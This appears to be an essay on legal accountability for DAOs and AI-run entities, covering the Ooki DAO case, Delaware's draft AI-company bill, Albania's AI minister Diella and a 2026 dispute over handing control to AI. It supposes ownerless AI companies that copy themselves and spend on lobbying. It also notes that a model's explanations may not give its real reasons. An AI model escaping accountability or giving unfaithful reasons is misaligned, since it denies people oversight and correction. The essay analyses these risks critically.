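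The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because people can suffer harm without anyone being responsible, as in List's example of the stampede. Even if somebody must be responsible here, it might be only the founders. Orrick's reply to the comparison with the internet is better. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys. The token holders later used the same keys for the same purpose, so the CFTC could sue them as a body too.

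Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes an industry lawyer, Jason Civalleri, who pointed out that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. In June 2023 Orrick decided the case by default. His *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. It also banned the DAO from further violations and ordered its website closed. According to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), the order extended to the companies that provided the site's hosting and domain name.

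Closing a website keeps out most customers, even though the program remains on the blockchain. Orrick remarked that closing the site might be the only way to give his ban any effect. His judgment is a less secure precedent than the size of the victory suggests, because he decided the case by default, which meant taking the plaintiff's factual claims as true.

### What a vote can cost

In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC defined the members of Ooki DAO as the people who vote their tokens, and held that members of a profit-making association without a corporate charter are personally liable for its debts. The settlement therefore had consequences for everyone else who had voted. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger (2022) disagreed in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*. She imagines two people who hold the same tokens, and points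 out that if only one of them votes on a proposal unrelated to the regulations, only that person becomes liable for the DAO's violations. Even a holder who voted to make the DAO obey the law would be liable, unlike one who ignored the vote.

Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting the violations, since they set up the DAO knowing what it would do and went on promoting it. This seems the fairer approach, because it depends on what a person did and knew. But it would have helped the CFTC less against a DAO whose founders had disappeared. Orrick's ruling on service avoids the unfairness she describes, because he thought token holders who didn't vote also belonged to the association. However, if other courts used that definition to decide who must pay, even more people would be at risk.

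Private plaintiffs have used a similar theory. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, customers who lost money when hackers attacked the same trading software sued the DAO and some of the people behind it. In March 2023, a federal court in southern California ruled that the DAO might be a general partnership, a business whose owners are each liable for all its debts. According to LexBlog, the plaintiffs had to show an association of two or more persons carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, and the court thought token holders' votes gave them enough control to qualify. The law firm Dechert warned in *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* that, if other courts agreed, merely owning a token could make someone liable.

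In a later case, the judge was more careful about who counts as a partner. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens issued by Lido DAO, which pools its users' ether so they can earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. He sued the DAO and several of its investors. In his *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim that Lido was a general partnership go ahead. He ruled that three investment firms could be partners because each allegedly "took an active role in its management or intended to do so", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). Two of the three were Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which had told Orrick that a DAO was only a technology.

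Chhabria did not think every token holder had joined the partnership. In a passage quoted by the news site CoinGeek, he reasoned that some holders may lack "the ability to meaningfully participate in DAO governance". This is close to how people ordinarily think about responsibility, since an investment firm with a large share of the votes can change what a DAO does and someone with ten tokens cannot. Like the ruling in *Sarcuni*, Chhabria's ruling only allowed a claim to proceed. Duane Morris (2025) reports that the parties were still in litigation in September 2025, when the court held that it was too late to move the dispute to private arbitration.

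Members can avoid much of this risk if their DAO registers. Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have each passed laws that offer DAOs a version of limited liability, under which a company's owners lose no more than they put in if the company cannot pay its debts. Wyoming's 2021 law requires a registered DAO to keep an agent in the state who can accept legal papers. Another Wyoming law, passed in 2024, created a form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members, and the members of Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, voted to adopt it in 2025. Members get protection from the DAO's debts in exchange for giving the authorities an address, which is much like the bargain companies have long made with the state.

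### If AI agents cast the votes

Code carried out some of the decisions in The DAO and Ooki DAO, but outsiders regained control by going through people. Ethereum's developers had to persuade the people who ran the network. The CFTC found two founders who still held tokens, and Orrick's order reached the companies that kept the website online.

People have begun to plan for AI agents to do the voting as well. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates to vote on behalf of token holders, many of whom never vote themselves. It expected people to keep control of the most important decisions, such as large payments. Early in 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested that each member of a DAO could have a personal AI agent that learned their views, voted on their behalf and asked them when it was unsure.

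In both plans people still own the tokens, so there would be someone to identify. Orrick addressed a similar situation in a footnote, observing that a holder who gave away her voting rights had still chosen to hold the token. By that reasoning, a holder who let an AI agent vote for her would remain a member of the association even if she never read a proposal. Under Chhabria's approach her position is less clear, because she could take part in governance but does not. She would also be harder to hold to account in any useful way, because other members would have to persuade her agent before a vote instead of arguing with her on the forum, and she might be unable to explain its vote afterwards.

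An organisation is a harder case if AI agents control its tokens and no person is entitled to them. California's definition and the test for a partnership both require two or more persons. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a body made up entirely of such agents would seem to fail both. Orrick did not have to consider this, since everyone accepted that Ooki's token holders were persons. The number of members might also show very little about how widely control is shared. If a thousand token holders were copies of one model with the same instructions, they might vote as one, and whoever wrote the instructions would have more influence than any investor in Lido.

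The founder would be the obvious person to look for. A court could decide that the founder still legally owned the tokens, or could use Mersinger's theory and find that the founder had helped the organisation break the rules. Neither ruling would stop the organisation if the founder was dead, unknown or no longer able to control the agents. The authorities would then have to turn to those who kept it running, such as the company that ran the AI model, the exchanges that changed its cryptocurrency into dollars and the operators of the blockchain. Some of them could cut it off, but it would be unfair to blame them for everything it did, because they would not have made its decisions.

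A state could also try to put such bodies on a public register. Delaware's artificial intelligence company, a legal form for companies managed by an AI agent, would do this. Registration gives a court an address for legal papers, but it works only for organisations whose founders choose to register or cannot do business without registering. Bean and Kistner already had a registered company, and they gave up control of its software to put themselves beyond the regulator's reach.

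## Delaware's artificial intelligence company: a company managed by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a law that would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, a legal person managed by an AI agent. The agent would run the business from day to day, and the company would own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its single owner would usually not have to pay its debts. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so a new kind of company that succeeds there could spread widely.

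AI agents already do some of a manager's work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Delaware's proposal would make an agent like Luna the legally recognised manager of a company.

### The rules in the draft

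John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in Fortune in July 2026. They argue that banning companies run by AI would not work. They want to give autonomous systems a legal identity, so that victims know whom to sue and there is money to pay them.

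The legal text is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would allow AICs only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can test something new under relaxed rules. These are its main provisions:

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Admission | A committee normally decides within 30 days, and applicants cannot appeal. During the trial only Delaware organisations can apply, not individuals. |
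| Capital | The company must hold at least a minimum amount in cash or similar assets, which the Secretary of State sets. Its total assets must exceed its debts by more than that minimum. |
| Logs | The agent must document every action it takes. The owner must keep the records for at least two years after the trial and show them to officials on request. |
| Disclosure | Before dealing with anyone, the company must explain that it is a temporary test, that its owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain. |
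| Excluded business | Banking. |
| Suspension | The official in charge can suspend or end a company's participation immediately and order it to close. |
| Dissolution | The company must also close if its owner decides so, if it has no owner, or if a court orders it for a reason such as too little capital. |
| Expiry | Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. |

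The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. It could excuse an applicant from state regulations and licensing requirements if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

A reporter for Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do that in practice. The draft excludes only banking, so preventing it would be up to the committee and federal regulators.

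The draft makes the owner harder to replace than the agent, even though the agent manages the company. If an AIC loses its agent, the owner must run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. If the owner dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves, the AIC loses its only member and has to close. Under the draft, only the owner can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

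The draft also addresses a problem that defeated prosecutors in the ferry case, that of finding a mind that counts as the company's. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A court could therefore decide a case without working out what happened inside the model. The knowledge rule might be harsh, however, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts. An AIC that sold a faulty heater might count as knowing about the fault because someone had once described it on an obscure forum.

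Another presumption in the draft favours the company by treating outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings, including its stated business. A supplier who signs a contract outside that business may therefore be unable to enforce it. Hobbes took a similar view of a seller who failed to check a broker's authority, but a seller with doubts could at least ask the broker in person.

### Who wrote it and who would benefit

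In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a resolution that led the state's AI commission to work on a sandbox with the Secretary of State. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) describes a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan that was working towards draft legislation, and a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed to propose a structure. Zeberkiewicz, of Richards, Layton & Finger, then did most of the drafting. Norm Ai (2026) says it leads a public-private partnership developing the rules for how businesses will take part. So the people who presented the plan in Fortune were an official who would help to run it and the head of a company helping to build it.

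Delaware would also gain revenue. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, and company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission in June 2026 that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The state therefore has a financial reason to want the experiment to succeed, yet its own officials must decide whether it has. Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan. In April, however, Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban called on social media for a state to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency.

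On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wanted details of any safety assessments and of the industry's involvement. He was concerned that owners and investors might escape liability for harm, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

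The inquiry may not last, because Robert Garcia, a Democrat, is due to take over the committee. Sprunt (2026), in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, reports that Garcia is already preparing investigations of people close to President Trump. Nobody had introduced Delaware's bill by 19 November 2026, and legislators do not expect to consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need a three-fifths majority in both houses.

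### Could software already run a company?

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might already allow software to control a company with no owner. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides.
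3. She transfers property to the LLC.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company that owns property, follows the program and has no members.

The model law that many states use normally dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Critics doubt that courts would accept a reading so far from what legislators intended, and the idea remains largely untested.

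According to Nay's current summary, he and the law professor Daniel Gervais argued in the journal Science in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. In July 2025, Patibanda-Sanchez said that an AI probably could not start an LLC under Delaware's existing rules, according to Government Technology. Both claims could be right, since a person could start the company and then leave an AI to run it.

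Delaware's draft would block Bayern's method for AICs, because an AIC without a member must close and the operating agreement cannot change that. The draft leaves the law on ordinary LLCs unchanged, so someone who wanted a company without an owner could still try the method with an ordinary LLC.

Other states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood in 2024. All three states applied the same rule to animals and features of the environment, so they would also refuse the status that New Zealand gave the Whanganui River. But these laws might not affect AICs, because the company, not the agent managing it, would be the legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 addressed such companies more directly, since it would also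 have barred AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

Morrison Foerster lists a Delaware law, in force since April 2026, that bars AI agents from being licensed as nurses or physicians. Delaware therefore seems willing to let an agent run a business while reserving some professional judgments for humans.

### The trouble with counting AI agents

Suppose an AI agent sends a restaurant a false invoice, and the restaurant wants to hold the agent responsible. The same model may be working for millions of other people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the fraud. The agent may have divided its work among five copies, only one of which wrote the invoice. By the time the restaurant complains, the owner may have installed a newer model that uses the old agent's name, notes and bank login. It is hard to say which of these things committed the fraud, or whether it still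 exists.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) divides this difficulty into two problems. The "thin" identity problem is connecting what an AI agent does to the humans who made or used it. The "thick" identity problem is telling AI agents apart as lasting units with stable goals. Solving the first would be enough if owners could control their agents perfectly. Since they cannot, the article argues, the law will sometimes need to influence the agents themselves, which requires distinguishing one agent from another.

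The article proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. In the restaurant's case, the invoice would carry an A-corp's name, and the restaurant could sue the A-corp without finding out how many copies were involved. The company's registration would lead to a human owner, which solves the thin problem.

The solution to the thick problem is more speculative. AI systems that control an A-corp can use its money to pursue their goals, but they can lose that money if another system wastes it or breaks the law, so they have reason to share control only with systems whose goals fit theirs. If they do, the systems behind each A-corp should come to behave like a single agent, however many copies there are and however often they change. This resembles List and Pettit's account of group agents, in which a group stays the same agent as its members come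 and go.

The first part of this answer is convincing, because company registers already let people sue a business without knowing who works there. The second part assumes that AI systems will care about a company's money beyond their current task and can tell what goals other systems have. An agent that stops running when it finishes a job may have no reason to avoid a court fining the company next month. Even agents that care might abandon a company in trouble and start another, so the A-corp would work better if new companies were expensive or hard to get.

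Delaware's AIC mainly addresses the thin problem. It has a named owner, a log and an office that accepts legal papers. The company stays the same legal person if its owner replaces the agent, but the owner must update the operating agreement if it no longer correctly describes the agent's structure, abilities and training.

### Limited liability without human managers

The usual argument for limited liability is that it encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run. Someone who buys a few shares in a railway cannot inspect the signals, and might not invest if she could lose her house because of one crash.

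In an ordinary company the rule protects owners but not the people who cause the harm. If a courier runs someone over, the victim can sue the courier as well as the company, and a manager who ordered him to speed may also be liable. An AIC's agent owns nothing, and a victim cannot sue it. The draft would therefore protect the owner of a business that may have no courier or manager to sue. An owner would still be liable for her own misconduct, for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business that she knew or should have known fell outside its stated purpose. These exceptions would not make a careful owner liable for a serious mistake by the agent.

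Suppose 100 AICs each manage the heating in one apartment building. Each has $50,000, and all their agents run on the same model. On a freezing night, a defect in the model leads every agent to turn off the boilers, and burst pipes cause $1 million of damage in each building. The damage totals $100 million, but the companies have only $5 million between them. If the victims can collect only from the companies, they are left with $95 million in losses.

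A single company with $5 million would have paid no more that night, but dividing the business reduces the payout when fewer buildings flood. If the defect had affected only five buildings, a single company could have paid the full $5 million, while five AICs would have paid $250,000 in total. Owning all 100 companies would cost only $100,000 a year in Delaware tax, plus setup fees. During the trial the owners would also need the committee's approval, which should make it difficult to divide a business this finely. That obstacle would disappear if Delaware later made AICs as easy to form as LLCs.

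But the victims might recover much more than $5 million under the draft. An owner must add money whenever it is needed to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. An AIC meets the standard only if its assets exceed its debts by more than the minimum capital. If the minimum was $50,000, the owner of each heating company would have to add more than $1 million after the accident, enough to pay for the damage and restore the minimum. Read literally, this duty would leave little of the limited liability that the draft promises elsewhere, and a court would have to decide which provision prevailed.

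The law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the proposed shield seemed too generous and insufficiently justified. Whether it is too generous depends partly on how courts would read the duty to add money. Even if courts read it in victims' favour, victims could collect only if the owner could pay, and the owner might be an LLC whose only valuable asset was the AIC. Applicants would have to prove that they had enough capital when they applied, but they could lose it before an accident. Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating how much an owner must contribute after an accident and requiring her to set the money aside.

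The victims might also sue the company that developed the defective model, since the draft protects only the AIC's owner. That could be the best way to recover the money if the developer was rich and its model was clearly at fault. But the developer might reply that the owner had used the model for something it was never meant to do.

### What supporters can say in reply

One reply is that insurance could cover what the company cannot pay. Insurance works well if accidents are independent. If each of the 100 heating companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage in a given year, there will be one accident a year on average, and a year with five or more will occur only about once in 300 years. An insurer could charge each company a little over $10,000 a year and keep a few million dollars in reserve.

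If the danger comes from a defect that all the companies share, the average cost is the same, but the claims arrive together. In most years nothing happens, and about once a century the insurer owes $100 million. The insurer would have to hold far more money, buy insurance of its own, or limit how many companies with the same model it covered. Such a limit might help by giving owners a reason to use different models. But the draft allows AICs to buy insurance and does not require it, so an owner who expected to avoid paying for a disaster would have little reason to buy enough.

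Supporters can also point to supervision. Applicants must swear that they can shut down their agent, and officials can stop a test if they have reasonable grounds to think that it is about to break the law or harm the state's residents. This power is much stronger than Parliament's over the East India Company, whose charter Parliament could seldom revoke before it was due for renewal. The committee could also attach conditions to its approval, such as a limit on the number of AICs that use one model. It would have to show only that the owner understood the test and had a sufficient plan to monitor it, end it and protect the AIC's business partners, not that the agent met List's conditions for being fit to be held responsible.

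Supervision works better against harms that build up slowly than against sudden ones. If an agent overcharged its customers for weeks, complaints could reach officials in time to stop it, but the heating failure would be over by morning. The agent also writes the log that officials would rely on, so they would need an independent way to check it. Most outsiders could not help, because the draft exempts many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

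Callahan argues that AICs would give victims someone to sue. He says that AI agents are already making transactions with no party clearly accountable when things go wrong, and he cites Morgan Stanley's decision to give agents access to trading platforms. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, likewise argues that existing law cannot close the accountability gap by itself. Courts need ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm, establish who authorised an action and ensure money is available to pay.

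An AIC would help with all of these, but victims today may already have somebody to sue. If a property company sets an AI agent to manage its boilers and the pipes burst, the tenants can sue the property company. Under the draft, they could sue the AIC, but as long as the AIC had enough capital at the time, they could not sue the owner merely because the agent was acting on the owner's behalf. They would be worse off if the owner was richer than the AIC. The bargain makes more sense when nobody can identify the agent's owner, but such an owner has little reason to apply to a committee.

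In 2020, the law professor Simon Chesterman accepted that most legal systems could create a new kind of legal person for AI, but argued that the need for someone to blame was not enough to show that they should. A legislature that wanted to compensate victims could make owners liable for their agents, or require them to buy insurance, without creating a new kind of company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez can answer that if the rules are too strict, businesses will move offshore or use anonymous networks that no court can reach. That is a real risk, although most businesses that want to manage buildings in Delaware need some presence there.

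### Companies that no person owns

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed going further than Delaware. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, he argued in the Financial Times for a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with no need for a human shareholder, owner or director.

Besides providing capital, an owner receives the profits, so she has something to lose if the company behaves badly, and she can close it. A company without an owner would keep its profits and could spend them on lawyers, lobbying or more computers. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that corporations have a right to spend money on political speech, reasoning partly that they are associations of citizens. That reasoning would not apply to a company with no people in it, but courts might still have to decide whether such a company has the right.

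Such a company could also copy itself. To start another, it would need only a second copy of its agent, some money and a registration form. If one company founded a new one every month, and each new company did the same, there would be 1,024 after ten months. If a court then closed one, the other 1,023 would remain, each with its own property and perhaps the same defect.

Delaware's draft has some protection against this. The committee must approve every AIC during the trial, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But an AIC's owner may be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and nothing in the draft requires that LLC to have human owners. An AIC could therefore set up an LLC, if its stated purpose allowed this, and the LLC could apply to own another AIC. If the committee approved the application, the new company would still have to name a human representative, but that person could represent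 hundreds of companies and know nothing about their business.

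## Albania's AI minister: public office given to software

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet and said that its minister for public procurement would be an AI system called Diella, after the Albanian word for sun. Public procurement is the process by which a government chooses the firms that build its roads and supply its hospitals. Rama was offering an AI system a public office, whereas Delaware's draft bill would let an AI agent manage a private company. More than a year after Rama's announcement, there is no good evidence that Diella has awarded any contracts.

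### From help desk to cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The chatbot told people which service they needed, and the website's existing software issued the documents. A later version could speak and appeared as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of an Albanian actress.

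Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for public contracts, "100 percent free from corruption". According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid independently. The aim was reasonable, because corruption in public contracts is one of the obstacles to Albania's goal of joining the European Union, and fixed criteria with a digital record could leave officials less room for favours.

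The legal position was more modest than the announcement suggested. When President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister, the third article of the decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so from the start a human was legally answerable for whatever Diella did.

Under Albania's constitution, anyone eligible for parliament can become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. The constitution also makes ministers responsible for directing their area of work. Gadget Review reports that constitutional scholars called Diella's appointment illegal because ministers must be human citizens. They seem to be right on the constitution's wording, if Diella really is a minister. But one can also read the decree as giving Rama a project to run, in which case Diella has only a minister's title.

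On 18 September Rama played parliament a video in which Diella said it was there to help people, not to replace them. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the government's programme. Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party voted for the new government, and the opposition did not vote. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked "Who will control Diella?", as reported in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*. His Democratic Party said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether software can be a minister.

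### What officials still decide

The government said it would transfer procurement to Diella gradually. Ordinarily, a committee of officials evaluates the bids, and a firm that thinks the committee made a mistake can appeal to the Public Procurement Commission. Alfapress' *AKSH in trouble again* describes how both bodies handled one of AKSHI's own tenders, a €4.8 million contract for internet connections. The commission suspended the tender after complaints about its documents, and a bidder later appealed against the committee's evaluation.

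Nothing suggests that Diella has taken over either job. Gadget Review says that it handles million-dollar procurement decisions without independent oversight, but this seems to describe what was announced rather than what Diella does. In February 2026 a Socialist member of parliament proposed a bill to take some contracting away from AKSHI. Vox News' *'Dangerous precedent'* (2026) reports that the bill would give the work to a technology company at least 51 per cent owned by the state. This would have been an obvious time to use Diella if it had been ready to run honest tenders.

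Rama also began to describe Diella differently. In October 2025 he announced that it was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants for members of parliament, which suggests that publicity was a large part of the project. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. The first aim fits the original chatbot rather well. That month he also announced a national AI programme. Albanian Insider Agency's *RAMA SHPALL PLANIN PËR AI* (2026) says that the programme will include compulsory training for public officials in using AI, which suggests that software is not about to replace them.

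### The agency behind the minister

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors carried out an operation against AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the operation led to measures against eight people, including the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. A court placed both women under house arrest. According to Politiko, prosecutors accuse two men of forming a criminal group to rig the agency's tenders, partly through violence and hostage-taking. Both men escaped arrest.

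Rama replaced Karçanaj in February 2026 but thanked her for her work. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's PM Introduces New AKSHI Director Amid Ongoing Investigation* reports that he said he expected her to "come out clean". The government later announced a new state company for digital services, but AKSHI remained. Politiko's *Under the shadow of tender investigations, AKSHI becomes the "brain"* reports that AKSHI was expected to become the authority coordinating AI across the country.

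These are accusations, and they concern tenders that people ran, so they do not show that Diella did anything corrupt. But they do reveal a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who write Diella's instructions may still take bribes even though software has no use for them. Suppose an official tells Diella to give ten extra points to any firm with a certain certificate, knowing that only his cousin's firm has one. Diella could then score every bid exactly as instructed, and the cousin would win. This rigging would also be harder to spot than bribery of a committee, because the public would have heard that Diella could not be bribed.

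### What an office asks of its holder

An office belongs to the state, not to the person who holds it, so if a minister signs a contract for a bridge and leaves the next day, the state still has to pay. Hobbes's theory of representation explains how one party's act can count as another's. It does not prevent a state from treating a machine's output as the state's own act, as governments already do when a computer sends out a tax bill.

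The harder requirement is that somebody must be able to hold the office-holder to account. A human example comes from the same cabinet, where the special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and minister for energy and infrastructure. Vox News' *The Constitutional Court and the case of Gent Cakaj* (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court lifted her suspension in December 2025, on the grounds that it might harm the state's interests. But in February 2026 the court left a suspension in force, and Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reported that parliament was expected to lift her immunity. A successor took over as deputy prime minister in March. The process was slow and politicians fought over it, but it was clear who was being held to account.

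Diella compares with a human minister as follows:

| | Human minister | Diella |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Parliament can ask her why she chose a bidder. | Parliament saw a video. Rama would have to answer. |
| Leaving office | She can resign, or the prime minister can have her dismissed. | Rama or AKSHI could switch it off, but it could not resign in protest. |
| Trial | Prosecutors can charge her, subject to her immunity. | Prosecutors could charge only the people who built, ran or used it. |

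Rama could serve the first purpose in Diella's place, but only partly. He could explain why he chose to use Diella, but he might not know why it had scored one bid above another. Diella could produce its own explanation, but, as with other language models, that explanation might not give the real reason for the score.

Switching Diella off would be an adequate substitute for dismissing a minister, but nothing took the place of a minister's ability to resign. A minister under pressure to favour a firm can resign in protest, as Nixon's attorney general did, and tell the newspapers why. A model trained to refuse improper requests would be a weak substitute if the people applying the pressure controlled its instructions.

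The Karçanaj case shows that prosecutors can pursue the people behind a system, which works when one of them has done something wrong. If everyone had acted carefully and Diella still excluded honest firms for years, there might be nobody to convict, which would leave a responsibility gap. The state could still compensate the firms.

The French computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told Arab News that a politician takes responsibility for a decision, whereas people may feel unable to challenge a machine they believe to be perfect. Rama's "100 percent" claim encouraged that belief. A losing bidder's complaint would be ordinary if a human committee had made the decision, but it may look like mere resentment when the minister is supposed to be incorruptible.

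To give Diella real power over contracts, Albania would need a law specifying whether its scores bind officials. Bidders would need reasons they could dispute and a panel of people to hear their appeals. Someone outside AKSHI would have to check every change to Diella's instructions, and a named official would have to answer for the results. If that official can overrule Diella and must defend its choices, she holds the office and Diella is her tool. Without such an official, the software may hold the office, but the public loses most of the protections that make an office safe to create.

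### The dispute of November 2026

Diella was a weak system despite its ministerial title, but in November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued about giving decisions to systems far more capable than people. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said that some employees had reached a consensus that people would hand over authority, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

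Unnamed sources cannot establish how common a view is inside a large company. Mills had firmer evidence about Amodei, whom she quoted from public interviews. In February 2026 he argued that people should let AI make the decisions when lives or safety are at stake. For example, if self-driving cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

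Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that people should not give up self-determination even if a central authority would decide more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

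Amodei also distinguished governing a society from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop, for example if people needed time to adapt to losing their jobs or if AI systems were building their successors with too little supervision.

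His rivals had already publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and his colleague Greg Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

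All three men reject AI government. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell or build systems that take over human work, but Anthropic's products should be judged by the same test. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring one about.

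The journalist Garrison Lovely attacks Amodei's appeal to democracy in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that nobody has voted on this. Amodei has said he favours some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, though he expects it to take years. Lovely's objection is serious for every company racing to build such AI, but it does not settle whether governing really differs from completing a task.

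### Awarding a contract is both

The distinction works well for designing a cancer drug, which an AI system can do without deciding who gets the drug, what it costs or whether it is safe enough to sell. It works less well for awarding public contracts, because choosing a winner is a task with a clear end but also spends taxpayers' money and decides which firms survive.

Suppose two firms bid to repair a road. Firm A would charge €4 million and take ten months, and Firm B would charge €4.4 million and take six. The software gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the faster bid 100 for speed, and scores the other bid in proportion:

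| | Price | Speed | Total if price counts for 90% | Total if each counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 60 | 96 | 80 |
| Firm B | 91 | 100 | 92 | 95 |

Firm A wins if price counts for 90 per cent, and Firm B wins if price and speed count equally. No calculation can show which weighting is correct, because that depends on how much taxpayers' money shorter roadworks are worth. If elected politicians or officials answerable to them choose the weights, the software is completing a task. If they tell it only to get the best deal for Albania, it has to choose the weights itself, and is then governing on a small scale.

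Amodei's distinction therefore helps if one applies it to parts of a decision instead of whole jobs. Software could check bids against published rules, while people set the rules and hear appeals. This division would rule out the minister Rama announced if Diella were to decide what counts as a good bid, but it would allow software that assists the evaluation committees.

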